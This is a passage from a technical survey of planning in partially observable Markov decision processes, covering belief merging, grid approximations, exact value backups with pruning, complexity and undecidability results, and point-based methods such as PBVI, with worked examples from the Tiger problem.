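Beliefs in Tiger merge this well because left and right growls are equally reliable, so they cancel exactly, and because the tiger stays where it is while the agent listens, so the order of the growls doesn't matter. If growls were correct 85% of the time when the tiger is on the left and 80% when it is on the right, opposite growls would no longer cancel, and the belief would depend on the separate counts of left and right growls. If the growls were equally reliable but the tiger changed sides with probability 0.05 before each one, the belief would depend on the whole sequence of growls since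 a door was last opened. A growl on the left followed by one on the right would give a probability of 0.44 that the tiger is on the left, while the opposite order would give 0.56.

| Version of Tiger | Distinct beliefs at depth 10 | Distinct beliefs at depth 90 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 21 | 181 |
| Unequally reliable growls | 66 | 4,186 |
| Tiger sometimes moves | up to 2,047 | up to 2.5 × 10²⁷ |
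| Histories, in every version | 60,466,176 | about 10⁷⁰ |

Once the tiger can move, the number of beliefs again grows exponentially with depth, and merging equal beliefs only lowers the base from 6 to 2. Merging still helps that much because opening a door discards all earlier evidence. A robot has no such reset if its position drifts a little with every move and its sensors vary in accuracy from place to place, and two different histories almost never give it exactly the same belief.

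Processes with deterministic transitions and observations are an exception, because the agent is uncertain only about where it started. For each possible starting state, it needs to track only which state that start would have led to by now, or that an observation has ruled it out. With n possible starting states, there are therefore at most (|S| + 1)ⁿ beliefs, however long the horizon. For 100 states and two possible starts, this bound is 10,201. For 100 possible starts it is about 10²⁰⁰, so the number of beliefs can be finite and still too large to manage. Vessaire, Chancelier and colleagues (2023), in *Contributions on complexity bounds for Deterministic Partially Observed Markov Decision Process*, improve an earlier bound for these problems and describe a subclass with fewer reachable beliefs.

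Most online planners do not merge beliefs, even equal ones. Ross and colleagues explain that a tree is simpler to maintain, since each belief has one parent and the planner passes a new value back to the root along a single path. With merging, the tree becomes a graph that may contain cycles, as in Tiger, where opening a door returns the belief to 0.5. The LAO* algorithm can handle cycles, but after expanding a belief it has to recompute the values of all that belief's ancestors until they stop changing. Choosing which belief to expand next also becomes harder, because an error at a belief affects the root through every path to that belief.

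POMCGS goes further and merges beliefs that are close but not identical. It measures the distance between two beliefs by summing the absolute differences between their probabilities, which gives 0 for identical beliefs and 2 for beliefs with no state in common. When a new belief lies within a threshold ξ of an existing one, POMCGS reuses the existing node. With ξ = 0.1 in Tiger, every belief above 0.97 would merge with 0.97, and likewise on the other side, so the infinite tree would fold into five nodes without harming the policy. With ξ = 0.3, the beliefs 0.85 and 0.97 could also merge, as they are 0.24 apart. The agent would then act the same after one growl as after two, whereas the best policy acts differently.

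You et al. found this trade-off in RockSample with 8 rocks. Raising ξ from 0.1 to 0.3 made the planner converge in fewer iterations, but to a worse policy. On a version with 15 rocks and over seven million states, POMCGS earned 16.28, against 16.57 to 18.32 for three online planners, and the leading offline method could not run because the model was too large. POMCGS failed on Laser Tag, a pursuit problem in which the robot doesn't know its own starting position, scoring −19.42 while the online planners scored around −9. You et al. suggest that merging may have removed distinctions the robot needed, or that their grouping of the 1.5 million possible laser readings was too crude. They leave open whether the method converges in general.

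### Covering the belief space with a grid

The alternative to following histories is to choose a fixed set of beliefs in advance and compute a value for each. The horizon then adds only one more sweep per step. Lovejoy's regular grid, which Hauskrecht (2000), in *Value-Function Approximations for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, describes and tests, contains every belief whose probabilities are all multiples of 1/M. Choosing such a belief amounts to distributing M equal portions of probability among the states, so the number of grid points is

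(M + |S| − 1)! / (M! (|S| − 1)!).

| States | Points with M = 5 | Points with M = 10 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 6 | 11 |
| 10 | 2,002 | 92,378 |
| 20 | 42,504 | 20,030,010 |
| 100 | 91,962,520 | about 4 × 10¹³ |

Storing one value for each point of the largest grid would take about 340 terabytes, and that grid is still very coarse. The uniform belief over 100 states gives each a probability of 0.01, while the nearest grid points give ten states 0.1 each and the other 90 states zero. The distance between them is 1.8, and the maximum possible is 2. The planner can interpolate between grid points, but none of them is near the uniform belief. M has to grow with the number of states to keep this distance small, which makes the size of the grid exponential in |S|.

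Dobson, Jog and Shiu (2026), in *Quasipolynomial-Time Planning for Decodable POMDPs*, use a rounding argument that shows how fine a grid must be to guarantee a given error. They apply it to a smaller set of probabilities, but it also works for whole beliefs. Let rewards lie between 0 and 1, and let the planner round its belief to a grid point after each step. If rounding moves the belief by at most η, it changes the value of the remaining steps by at most Hη, so the errors over H steps add up to at most H²η. For a horizon of 10, keeping the total error to 1 out of a possible 10 requires η = 0.01. With 10 states, their rounding rule moves a belief by up to 18/M, so M must be 1,800, and the grid has about 6 × 10²³ points. The bound is pessimistic, but it guarantees little for a grid with M = 10.

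A grid therefore exchanges one curse for the other, as Golowich, Moitra and Rohatgi (2022) put it in *Planning in Observable POMDPs in Quasipolynomial Time*. The time needed to search a belief tree grows exponentially with the horizon but only quadratically with the number of states, while a grid scales well with the horizon but poorly with the number of states. A tree with six branches per step outgrows the M = 10 grid for 10 states at depth 7, and the one for 100 states at depth 18. Grids suit problems with few states and long horizons, while search works better when there are many states and a few steps of foresight are enough. Dobson and colleagues write that general planning algorithms still either take at least exponential time or don't guarantee the quality of the plan. Avoiding both curses requires further assumptions, such as that a modest number of beliefs can represent all the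 reachable ones.

Much of a regular grid also covers beliefs that the agent never holds. Hauskrecht tested this on a maze with 20 states by comparing upper bounds on the optimal value. A grid of 80 points, chosen by simulating where the agent's belief would go, gave a tighter bound than a regular grid of 210 points. Adding points at random hardly improved the bound, even with 400. Random points tend to fall in the middle of the belief space, where the agent is very unsure which state it is in. The beliefs that follow from a known state in this maze spread over only a few states, so they lie at the edge.

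Another way to save memory is to round beliefs and learn values only for the rounded beliefs the agent visits. RTDP-Bel does this by rounding each probability to a multiple of 1/k. Ross and colleagues report that in RockSample with 8 rocks, it usually used up a gigabyte of memory before it performed well.

### What faster hardware buys

A computer F times faster can search ln F / ln(|A||Z|) levels deeper in the same time. The table gives the gain from a thousandfold speed-up.

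| Branches per step, \|A\|\|Z\| | Extra levels |
| --- | --- |
| 6 (Tiger) | 3.9 |
| 40 (the grid robot with four actions and ten observations) | 1.9 |
| 1,000 | 1.0 |

If computers doubled in speed every two years, a full search of Tiger could go one level deeper about every five years. Searching 90 levels instead of 10 would require a computer about 10⁶² times faster, but any laptop can search 90 levels if equal beliefs are merged.

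Parallel hardware has nevertheless made planners much faster. *Vectorized Online POMDP Planning* (Hoerger, Sudrajat and Kurniawati, 2025) presents VOPP, a planner that runs entirely on a graphics processor and simulates up to 60,000 runs at once. Earlier parallel planners chose each action by comparing value estimates that other simulations were still updating, so the simulations had to wait for one another. VOPP avoids this by drawing actions at random from a policy that it updates between batches. It found near-optimal plans at least 20 times faster than HyP-DESPOT, the best earlier parallel planner, and over 100 times faster on some problems.

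In a full search of Tiger, speed-ups of 20 and 100 times would add 1.7 and 2.6 levels. VOPP gains more from its speed because it samples only some of the paths through the tree instead of completing each level. Belief trees are also poorly suited to graphics processors. *Vec-QMDP* (2026) points out that these processors run threads in groups that execute the same instruction together. When simulations in one group take different branches, the processor runs the branches one after another, and part of its capacity sits idle.

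## Exact planning and its proven limits

Exact planning represents the value function as a finite list of vectors that gives the correct value at every belief. A grid-based method stores values only for selected beliefs and has to estimate the rest.

Each vector belongs to a conditional plan. A plan for t steps consists of a first action and, for each observation that may follow, a plan for the remaining t − 1 steps. Its expected return depends on the true state, so it can be written as an α-vector, with one number α(s) per state. For an agent with belief b, the plan is worth the average Σ_s b(s) α(s), which is a linear function of b. The agent is free to choose the best plan for its belief, so with t steps to go

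V_t(b) = max over α in Γ_t of Σ_s b(s) α(s),

where Γ_t is the set of vectors for all t-step plans. There are finitely many actions and observations, and so finitely many plans.

With one step left in Tiger, the agent has three plans. Each has a vector that gives its value if the tiger is on the left, then its value if the tiger is on the right: [−1, −1] for listening, [10, −100] for opening the right door, and [−100, 10] for opening the left door. Each vector is a straight line when plotted against the probability that the tiger is on the left, and V₁ is the upper edge of the three lines. An upper edge of straight lines can only bend upwards, so the value function is convex. This means that the average value of the beliefs that information may lead to is at least the value of the belief before it, so information never lowers the agent's expected return.

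### The exact backup

A backup builds Γ_t from Γ_{t−1}. Pineau and colleagues set it out in three steps:

1. Project. For each action a, observation z and old vector α, compute α^{a,z}(s) = γ Σ_s′ T(s, a, s′) O(s′, a, z) α(s′). This is what the old plan contributes, seen from one step earlier, if the agent follows it after observing z.
2. Cross-sum. For each action, pick one projected vector per observation, in every possible combination. Add up the vectors in each combination, together with the reward R(s, a).
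3. Union. Put the results for all the actions into one set.

None of these steps involves a belief. The Bellman equation multiplies the value of each next belief by Pr(z | b, a), while the belief update divides by the same probability, so the probabilities cancel. The result is linear in b, so one calculation on the old vectors is valid for all beliefs.

One plan in Tiger is to listen, then open the right door after a growl on the left or listen again after a growl on the right. Projecting [10, −100] through a growl on the left multiplies its entries by 0.85 and 0.15, which gives [8.5, −15]. Projecting [−1, −1] through a growl on the right gives [−0.15, −0.85]. Without discounting, adding these and the −1 for the first listen gives the plan's vector, [7.35, −16.85].

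The cross-sum makes the set grow very quickly. Each action has |Γ_{t−1}| choices for each of |Z| observations, so

|Γ_t| = |A| |Γ_{t−1}|^|Z|.

Tiger has 3 one-step plans, 27 two-step plans, 2,187 three-step plans, 14,348,907 four-step plans and about 618 trillion five-step plans. Tag, with 5 actions and 30 observations, already has about 5 × 10²¹ two-step plans.

This growth is far worse than the belief tree's. A four-step search of Tiger from one starting belief has to choose an action at no more than 1 + 6 + 36 + 216 = 259 beliefs, and it can settle each choice separately because each is for a single known belief. The exact backup has to cover every possible belief, so it keeps every combination of choices that might be best at some belief.

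### Pruning useless vectors

Most of the combinations are not best anywhere. Of Tiger's 27 two-step plans, five are enough to give the correct value at every belief.

| Plan | Value if the tiger is on the left | Value if it is on the right | Best when the probability of tiger-left is |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Open the right door, then listen | 9 | −101 | above 0.98 |
| Listen; open the right door after a growl on the left, otherwise listen | 7.35 | −16.85 | 0.61 to 0.98 |
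| Listen twice | −2 | −2 | 0.39 to 0.61 |
| Listen; open the left door after a growl on the right, otherwise listen | −16.85 | 7.35 | 0.02 to 0.39 |
| Open the left door, then listen | −101 | 9 | below 0.02 |

Some vectors are easy to discard because a single other vector is better in every state. Wherever the tiger is, listening once and then opening the door away from the growl is worth −7.5, while listening twice is worth −2.

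Others are harder to spot. With three steps left, one plan ignores the first growl, listens again, and opens the right door if the second growl is on the left. Its vector is [6.35, −17.85], and no other vector is better in both states. But it is the average of two others, [4.9475, −5.2275] and [7.7525, −30.4725]. At any belief, the better of those two is worth at least as much as their average, so the agent never needs the first plan.

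Linear programming finds such cases. To test a vector α against a set W, the planner looks for the belief b that maximises a margin δ, subject to

Σ_s b(s) α(s) ≥ δ + Σ_s b(s) α′(s) for every other α′ in W,

with the b(s) non-negative and adding up to 1. If the largest δ is positive, α is strictly the best vector at that belief, which is called a witness. If not, the planner discards α. The program has |S| + 1 variables and a constraint for each competing vector.

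Lark's procedure keeps these programs small by comparing each candidate only with the vectors already found to be best at some belief. It starts with the best vector at each belief that assigns probability 1 to a single state, then tests the other candidates one at a time. When it finds a witness, a belief where the candidate has a higher value than every vector kept so far, it adds the best remaining vector at that belief, which may not be the one it was testing.

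Pruning after every backup also leaves fewer vectors for the next cross-sum. In undiscounted Tiger the effect is large:

| Steps to go | Plans without pruning | Candidates when earlier sets are pruned | Vectors kept |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | 27 | 27 | 5 |
| 3 | 2,187 | 75 | 7 |
| 4 | 14,348,907 | 147 | 5 |

The number of plans kept falls at the fourth step. There is now enough time left to profit from a second round, so opening a door becomes the best first action at any belief above 0.93 and replaces several plans that called for listening again.

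### Witness and Incremental Pruning

The exhaustive method forms the whole cross-sum before pruning it, so its work still grows exponentially with |Z|. If one action has five possible observations, each with ten projected vectors, the method must test 100,000 combinations, even if only 50 are needed.

The Witness algorithm, which Littman, Cassandra and Kaelbling analysed in 1996, avoids listing the combinations. It works on one action at a time and starts from a plan that is best at some belief. It examines that plan's neighbours, which differ from it in what the agent does after a single observation. If the list of plans is incomplete, some neighbour of a listed plan must beat the whole list at some belief, and a linear program can find that belief. The algorithm adds the best plan at that belief and continues until no neighbour improves on the list. In the example, each plan has 5 × 9 =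 45 neighbours, and the algorithm solves about 2,300 linear programs.

Incremental Pruning, a method from Zhang and Liu, cross-sums the vectors for the first two observations, prunes the result, cross-sums what is left with the vectors for the third, and so on. Cassandra, Littman and Zhang (1997), in *Incremental Pruning*, proved that the intermediate sets never grow larger than the final one. The example therefore needs at most 100 tests for the first two observations and 500 for each of the remaining three observations, or 1,600 in all.

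They also introduced a variant called restricted region, which tests each sum of two vectors mainly against other sums that share one of those vectors. This may require slightly more linear programs, but each has fewer constraints. The table gives running times in seconds on a workstation of the era, with an eight-hour limit.

| Problem | States, actions, observations | Steps | Vectors at the end | Exhaustive | Witness | Incremental Pruning | Restricted region |
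| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Part painting | 4, 4, 2 | 371 | 9 | 1,117 | 5,608 | 4,249 | 5,226 |
| 4x4 maze | 16, 4, 2 | 374 | 20 | 217 | 3,226 | 1,557 | 909 |
| Network | 7, 4, 2 | 14 | 438 | over 28,800 | 6,423 | 1,067 | 723 |
| Shuttle | 8, 3, 5 | 7 | 481 | over 28,800 | 1,677 | 201 | 146 |
| Aircraft identification | 12, 6, 5 | 4 | 258 | over 28,800 | 417 | 234 | 166 |
| 4x3 maze | 11, 4, 6 | 8 | 436 | over 28,800 | 727 | 346 | 157 |
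| 4x3 maze, position visible | 11, 4, 11 | 367 | 4 | over 28,800 | 25 | 23 | 23 |

Incremental Pruning was faster than Witness on all nine test problems. The exhaustive method finished only three, each with two observations, but on part painting and the 4x4 maze it was about four times faster than the next fastest method. With so few observations and vectors, there are few combinations to list, so the more sophisticated methods save little.

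Pruning removes only the vectors that an exact solution doesn't need, and many can remain. The Shuttle problem has only eight states, yet its value function has 481 vectors after seven steps. When Cassandra and colleagues ran it for two more steps, the restricted-region method's running time rose from 146 to 2,768 seconds, an average increase of more than fourfold per step, and Witness did not finish within eight hours. In the worst case, the number of vectors is exponential, and an exact method that writes out the value function has to produce all of them.

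In the 4x3 maze, the number of vectors needed depends heavily on what the agent observes. When the agent sees its position, four vectors are enough even for 367 steps. Its uncertainty ends after the first move, so it needs just one plan for each possible first action. When it doesn't see its position, the same maze needs 436 vectors after eight steps.

A follow-up paper, *Planning with Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, sped up Incremental Pruning further by solving fewer and smaller linear programs, but concluded that exact algorithms alone are unlikely to solve large POMDPs. It proposed using their techniques inside approximate algorithms. Point-based methods later gave up exactness by keeping only the vectors that are best at a chosen set of beliefs.

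### Why a better algorithm is unlikely

Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis (1987) proved in *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes* that finite-horizon planning in POMDPs is PSPACE-complete. This is strong evidence against a fast algorithm, even one that plans only for a known starting belief, without computing the value of every other belief or writing out any vectors.

PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve using memory polynomial in the size of the input, with no limit on time. A problem is PSPACE-complete if it belongs to this class and every other problem in the class can be translated into it in polynomial time. A polynomial-time algorithm for such a problem would therefore yield one for every problem in PSPACE. Since PSPACE includes NP, this would imply P = NP, though nobody has proved that such an algorithm is impossible.

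*Reward Objectives for Robust (PO)MDPs* (2026) restates a simple question for which the hardness holds. Given a POMDP with nonnegative costs and a horizon no longer than the number of states, does some policy have an expected total cost of zero? Such a policy must avoid every positive cost with certainty, so the answer depends only on which states are possible. The difficulty therefore doesn't come from calculating with precise probabilities.

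Planning is in PSPACE because a depth-first search of the belief tree stores only the current path, so it needs little memory even though it takes exponential time.

To prove hardness, Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis translate quantified Boolean formulas into POMDPs. Such a formula has the form "there is an x₁ such that for all x₂ there is an x₃ such that …", followed by a list of clauses that must all be true. Deciding whether these formulas are true is a standard PSPACE-complete problem. The POMDP turns the formula into a game:

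1. The process secretly picks one clause at random.
2. It goes through the variables in order. The agent chooses the value of each "there is" variable. For each "for all" variable, the process flips a coin and shows the agent the result.
3. The hidden state records which clause the process picked and whether any value so far has made it true.
4. At the end, the agent pays 1 if that clause is still false.

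The agent never learns which clause counts, so it can be sure of avoiding a penalty only if its choices make every clause true however the coins land. A policy that guarantees this exists exactly when the formula is true.

The clauses "x or y" and "not x or not y" are both true only when x and y differ. If the coin flip sets y first, the agent sees the result and sets x to the opposite value, so it incurs no cost. If the agent has to choose x first, y will equal x half the time. One of the two clauses is then false, and there is a 1/2 chance that it is the one that counts, so the expected cost is 1/4.

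A formula with 100 clauses and 50 variables needs a POMDP with only about 10,000 states, but if coin flips set half the variables, the agent has to plan for 2²⁵, or about 34 million, sequences of results. The belief is always easy to compute, because the clauses stay equally likely and the agent knows which of them are true so far.

Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis also showed that the fully observed case is P-complete, so it can be solved in polynomial time but probably not much faster on parallel computers. *Ergodic Unobservable MDPs* (2024) notes that finite-horizon planning with no observations is NP-complete. By these classes, planning with no observations is easier than planning with partial observations, because an agent that observes nothing needs only a fixed list of actions, which is short and quick to check, while one that receives observations needs a plan for every sequence of them.

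### Policies with no short description

A second result of Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis also makes it unlikely that we could get around slow planning by having a powerful computer plan once and give the agent a compact policy. As Golowich and colleagues report it, optimal policies have no polynomial-size description unless PSPACE equals a much smaller class called Σ₂ᵖ.

With two possible observations at each step and 50 steps, a policy written as a table of histories has about 2 × 10¹⁵ entries. The theorem also covers policies written as a compact program that computes each action when the agent needs it.

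To see why, suppose that every POMDP had an optimal policy given by a short, fast program. The zero-cost question would then ask whether there is a short program that has zero cost for all possible runs. Σ₂ᵖ is the class of problems with this form, one "there is" followed by one "for all". A general PSPACE problem alternates between the two many times, and few researchers expect all those alternations to reduce to one.

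Planning over beliefs doesn't avoid this problem, because the rule that assigns an action to each belief may still have no short description. Golowich and colleagues extend the result to approximately optimal policies, under a stronger assumption of the same type. Even a description of quasipolynomial size, roughly n^(log n) for an input of size n, would generally not be enough.

A designer can require a small policy and accept a lower return. According to *The Complexity of Optimal Small Policies*, finding the best small policy is NP^PP-complete, whereas finding the best policy of any size is PSPACE-complete. Even calculating the expected reward of a given small policy is complete for PP, a class between NP and PSPACE, because the exact calculation sums over exponentially many histories. Simulation can estimate this reward much more easily.

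The smallest policies are memoryless, meaning they react only to the latest observation. *Nonapproximability Results for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Lusena, Goldsmith and Mundhenk, 2001) shows that no polynomial-time algorithm can always find a memoryless policy at least as good as the average one, unless P = NP. The proof uses 3SAT, the problem of choosing true or false for each variable so that every clause in a list of three-part clauses is true. The agent is asked about one variable after another, and all questions about the same variable look alike, so a memoryless agent must give the same answer each time. It earns 1 if its answers make every clause true and 0 otherwise. If such answers exist, the average is above 0, so only policies that give them reach it.

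### Settling for an approximate answer

The 1987 result does not rule out good approximations. In the game above, the agent's expected cost may be very small even when the formula is false. With 100 clauses and 25 coin flips, the best policy might fail on one clause after one sequence of flips, for an expected cost of 1/(100 × 2²⁵), or about 3 × 10⁻¹⁰. An algorithm with an error of one in a million could not distinguish this from zero, but the difference is too small to matter in practice.

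Lusena and colleagues close most of this gap. They show that, for POMDPs with non-negative rewards, a polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee at least a fixed fraction of the optimal value, even just 1%, only if P = PSPACE.

The proof needs formulas for which the probability of winning is very different in the yes and no cases. A theorem about interactive proofs supplies them by translating any PSPACE problem into a game against coin flips. For any chosen constant c, the agent can win this game with probability above 1 − 2⁻ᶜ if the answer to the problem is yes, but only with probability below 2⁻ᶜ if it is no.

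In the POMDP, the agent and coin flips first set the values of the n variables. The agent must then give each value again as the process goes through the clauses. The state is too small to record all the values, so the agent could change its answers to suit each clause. To deter this, the process stores one random variable and its value from the start of each round, hidden from the agent. If the agent contradicts that value during the clause checks, the process enters a penalty state and the agent never earns anything again.

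One round isn't enough, because an agent that cheats has a fair chance of escaping detection. But over k rounds, cheating can add at most 2n to the agent's total reward, no matter how large k is. The agent can therefore earn at least k(1 − 2⁻ᶜ) if the answer is yes, and at most k·2⁻ᶜ + 2n if it is no. With n = 20 variables, c = 10 and k = 10,000 rounds, these totals are about 9,990 and 50. An algorithm that always came within a factor of 100 of the optimum could distinguish the two cases, and so could solve a PSPACE-complete problem.

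Guaranteeing an error of at most k points is no easier when rewards can be of any size, because multiplying all the rewards by a large number makes a fixed error as small as desired relative to the optimum. This argument fails when rewards are confined to a fixed range, but Golowich and colleagues cite proofs that guaranteeing a constant error is PSPACE-hard in that case too. None of these results depends on the Exponential Time Hypothesis, as some later lower bounds for POMDPs do.

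### Infinite horizons and undecidability

With no limit on the horizon, no algorithm can determine for every POMDP whether some policy is worth more than a given threshold. Madani, Hanks and Condon (1999) proved this in *On the Undecidability of Probabilistic Planning* for discounted rewards, undiscounted rewards and long-run averages.

One limit on exact planning follows from a result about probabilistic finite automata, which are machines with finitely many states that read a string of letters and, at each letter, move to a new state at random. No algorithm can decide, for every such machine, whether some string makes it accept with a probability above a given threshold. The machine becomes a POMDP if letters are actions and the agent cannot see the machine's state. A plan is then a string, and it is good enough if the machine accepts it with a probability above the threshold. So no algorithm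 can decide, for every POMDP, whether a good enough plan exists when plans can be any length.

A planner can approximate discounted values as closely as it likes by searching deep enough, which seems to conflict with undecidability. To compare the optimal value with a threshold, the planner can compute lower and upper bounds on that value at depth D. If the threshold lies outside the bounds, the comparison is settled. Otherwise, the planner searches deeper.

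In Tiger with γ = 0.95, the agent can always listen forever, which is worth −20, and can never earn more than 10 a step, which is worth 200 in total. The two bounds at depth D are therefore at most 220 × 0.95^D apart. The optimal value from the belief 0.5 is about 19, so 79 steps are enough to confirm that it is above 15. The procedure fails only if the threshold exactly equals the optimal value. The bounds then keep converging on the threshold, but the planner cannot rule out a tiny difference at any depth. For Tiger, a short calculation with the known best policy would show that the two are equal, but no algorithm can recognise such ties in every POMDP. This hardly matters in practice, since a planner rarely needs to know whether a policy is worth exactly 19.37 or slightly more.

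The same pattern appears when the agent cares about risk. *Reward Objectives for Robust (PO)MDPs* considers the average discounted reward over the worst share of outcomes. It finds that whether this average can exceed zero is undecidable, even if the agent always receives the same observation. The average can still be approximated to any precision.

Without discounting, approximation fails as well. The abstract of the 1999 paper extends its results to approximation in general, but the journal version, *On the undecidability of probabilistic planning and related stochastic optimization problems* (Madani, Hanks and Condon, 2003), limits this to undiscounted objectives. Under these objectives, a reward in the distant future counts as much as one today, so searching to a fixed depth cannot bound how much reward the planner has missed. *Approximating the Reachability Value of Posterior-Deterministic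 POMDPs* (Fijalkow, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) reports that no algorithm can compute an agent's maximum chance of eventually reaching a goal to within even 1/3 for every POMDP. When the agent sees the state, linear programming finds this chance in polynomial time.

| Objective | Comparing the optimal value with a threshold | Approximating the optimal value |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Total reward, finite horizon | PSPACE-complete | PSPACE-hard |
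| Discounted reward, unlimited horizon | Undecidable | Possible by truncation, but slow |
| Chance of ever reaching a goal | Undecidable | Undecidable |
| Long-run average reward | Undecidable | Undecidable |

Fijalkow and colleagues also found a class of POMDPs in which the chance of reaching a goal can be approximated. In this class, the current state, the action and the observation together determine the next state, so the number of states the agent considers possible never increases. Tiger belongs to the class if opening a door ends the game, because the tiger stays put while the agent listens.

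Long-run averages can be approximated in revealing POMDPs, where the agent is certain to learn the exact state eventually. The approximation problem is EXPTIME-complete, according to *The Complexity of Approximating the Value in Revealing POMDPs* (2026). EXPTIME, the class of problems solvable in exponential time, is known to be larger than P, so this rules out a polynomial-time algorithm without assuming that P differs from PSPACE.

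### How typical the hard problems are

These theorems all concern the worst case, and their proofs use unusual POMDPs. Golowich and colleagues point out that the simpler of the 1987 reductions, which proves NP-hardness, gives the agent no observations about the hidden state. The POMDPs built from probabilistic automata don't either. In the PSPACE reduction, the agent sees the coin flips, but they carry no information about which clause the process selected. The approximation proof also depends on the agent not knowing which variable is stored in the hidden state.

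Robots and doctors usually get some evidence about what they cannot see. Even if a sensor reports the true position only half the time and a random position otherwise, repeated readings soon make the position fairly clear. The reductions do not prove that planning with such a sensor is hard, which is why Golowich and colleagues looked for faster algorithms when every observation is informative.

Lusena and colleagues stress that the theorems rule out only a guarantee covering every problem, and that existing methods may be both fast and nearly optimal on many problems. They advise designers to stop pursuing guaranteed speed and guaranteed quality together, and suggest that experiments may be the best way to judge an approximation in a reasonable time.

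A problem that is small or comes from an application can still be hard to solve exactly. The exact methods struggled after nine steps on Shuttle, which has eight states, but completed 374 steps with 20 vectors on the 4x4 maze, which has 16. Worst-case complexity does not predict this difference because it describes how the hardest problems scale but does not identify them.

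## Planning at selected beliefs

Exact planning keeps a vector for every region of the belief space, including regions the agent will never enter. Point-based methods choose a finite set of beliefs, B, and keep only the vector that is best at each of them. These vectors still give a value for every other belief, but that value may be too low.

### The point-based backup

To back up a belief b, the planner projects the old vectors one step back, as in the exact backup. It then builds one new vector:

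1. For each action and each observation, pick the projected vector with the highest value at b.
2. For each action, add up the vectors picked for its |Z| observations, together with the reward R(s, a).
3. Keep the sum for the action with the highest value at b.

Because b is known, the planner can settle each observation separately and needs no cross-sum.

In Tiger with two steps left, no discounting and a belief of 0.85 that the tiger is on the left, the agent can listen first. For a growl on the left, the projected vectors are worth 4.98 for opening the right door, −0.75 for listening again and −72.03 for opening the left door. For a growl on the right, listening again is best, at −0.26. Adding the best vector for each growl to the −1 for listening gives [7.35, −16.85], which is worth 3.72 at this belief. Opening the right door at once would be worth −7.5. The exact backup produces the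 same best vector at this belief, but it has to form all 27 plans first.

The saving is much larger when there are many observations. In Tag, with 5 actions and 30 observations, an exact backup of 256 vectors would produce about 9 × 10⁷² candidates. A point-based backup computes 5 × 30 × 256 = 38,400 projected vectors and returns at most one vector per chosen belief.

Projecting the old vectors takes on the order of |S|²|A||Z||B| operations, and comparing them at every chosen belief takes |S||A||Z||B|². The total for one backup of the whole set is

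O(|A||Z||S||B|(|S| + |B|)).

This is polynomial, and the set of vectors doesn't grow with the horizon, so each further step costs the same as the last.

Pineau and colleagues start with a vector whose value in every state is R_min/(1 − γ), the lowest that any policy could earn. The computed values then never exceed the true optimum, because leaving out a vector can only lower the value function. A vector also gives the slope of the value function, which the single number stored at each grid point does not, so a backup at one belief often improves the values of its neighbours.

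### How large the error can be

Pineau and colleagues prove a bound on the error of these values. Let δ be the largest distance from any reachable belief to the nearest belief in B, where distance is again the sum of the absolute differences in probability. After any number of backups, the value at a reachable belief differs from the exact value for the same number of steps by at most

(R_max − R_min) δ / (1 − γ)².

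The proof begins with the error from a single backup. Let b′ be the belief where the planner loses most, and b the nearest belief in B. The planner has kept α, the best vector at b, and has missed α′, the best vector at b′. It therefore loses Σ_s b′(s)(α′(s) − α(s)). The same sum taken at b is zero or negative, because α is at least as good as α′ there, so subtracting it cannot make the total smaller. The loss is then at most

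Σ_s (b′(s) − b(s))(α′(s) − α(s)) ≤ δ (R_max − R_min)/(1 − γ).

The inequality holds because the returns of two plans differ by at most (R_max − R_min)/(1 − γ). Each later backup multiplies the existing error by γ and adds at most this much again. Summing the series gives the second factor of 1/(1 − γ).

The bound can be extremely loose. Suppose a planner for Tiger, with γ = 0.95, uses only the beliefs 0.03, 0.15, 0.5, 0.85 and 0.97. An agent that starts at 0.5 and follows the best policy never holds any other belief, so repeated backups converge to the optimal value at all five. All the other reachable beliefs lie above 0.97 or below 0.03, which makes δ about 0.06. The rewards span 110 points, so the bound is 110 × 0.0604/0.0025, or about 2,660 points. This is uninformative because no two policies in this problem can differ by more than 2,200 points.

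The bound is tighter than this trivial limit only when δ is below 1 − γ. Pineau and colleagues observed the same looseness in Tag, where the planner's performance levelled off at around 250 beliefs. Their error estimates became tighter than the trivial limit only when the set had more than 870 beliefs, the number of states in the problem. They still found the estimates useful for deciding which beliefs to add.

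A small δ is easy to achieve in Tiger. A set of 15 beliefs, covering leads of up to seven growls on either side, brings the bound below half a point, because further growls hardly change a belief that is already near certainty. In most problems, reachable beliefs are more spread out. If they fill the belief space, halving δ multiplies the number of beliefs needed by about 2^(|S| − 1), which is 512 for 10 states and about 10³⁰ for 101 states. With 10 states, comparing volumes shows that δ = 0.01 requires at least 10¹⁶ beliefs.

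A planner could instead include every belief within t steps of the start, as a full lookahead does, but the number of beliefs grows exponentially with t. *Point-Based POMDP Algorithms* (Smith and Simmons, 2012) combines the two approaches by allowing wider gaps between beliefs that take longer to reach. In one version of its bound, with γ = 0.95, the allowed distance to the nearest belief in B is ten times as large for a belief 90 steps away as for the starting belief. Allowing these wider gaps makes the constant in the bound nearly four times larger. The bound ignores how probable a belief is, although Smith and Simmons report that ignoring probability when choosing beliefs hurts performance in practice.

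### How the methods choose beliefs

PBVI dates from 2003, Perseus and HSVI from 2004, and SARSOP from 2008. All four use the point-based backup and differ mainly in which beliefs they collect and the order in which they back them up.

Point-based value iteration (PBVI) starts with a set B containing only the agent's initial belief, then alternates between backing up every belief in B and roughly doubling the size of B. One of its rules for adding beliefs is meant to spread them out. For each belief in B, the planner simulates every action once to get one candidate per action, then adds the candidate farthest from its nearest neighbor in B.

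Suppose that moves in the four-cell corridor always succeed and that the agent is equally likely to be in any of the three ordinary cells. If it goes west and does not see the goal, it must be in the westernmost cell, and this belief is 4/3 away from the old one. If it goes east and does not see the goal, it could be in either of two cells, and this belief is 2/3 away. Given these two beliefs, PBVI adds the first because it is farther from the old one. If either simulated move reaches the goal, PBVI instead adds the resulting belief, which is at the maximum distance of 2.

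A later rule, greedy error reduction, also takes into account how likely each belief is, by multiplying the error estimated from the error bound by the probability of the observation that leads to that belief. In the corridor, the estimated error is 4.28 at the goal and 2.93 in the westernmost cell. But after a move west, the agent is twice as likely to be in the westernmost cell as at the goal, so the weighted errors are 1.43 at the goal and 1.95 in the westernmost cell, and the planner adds the belief in the westernmost cell. Choosing beliefs took less than 1% of the planning time in the experiments, so a more careful rule adds little to the total.

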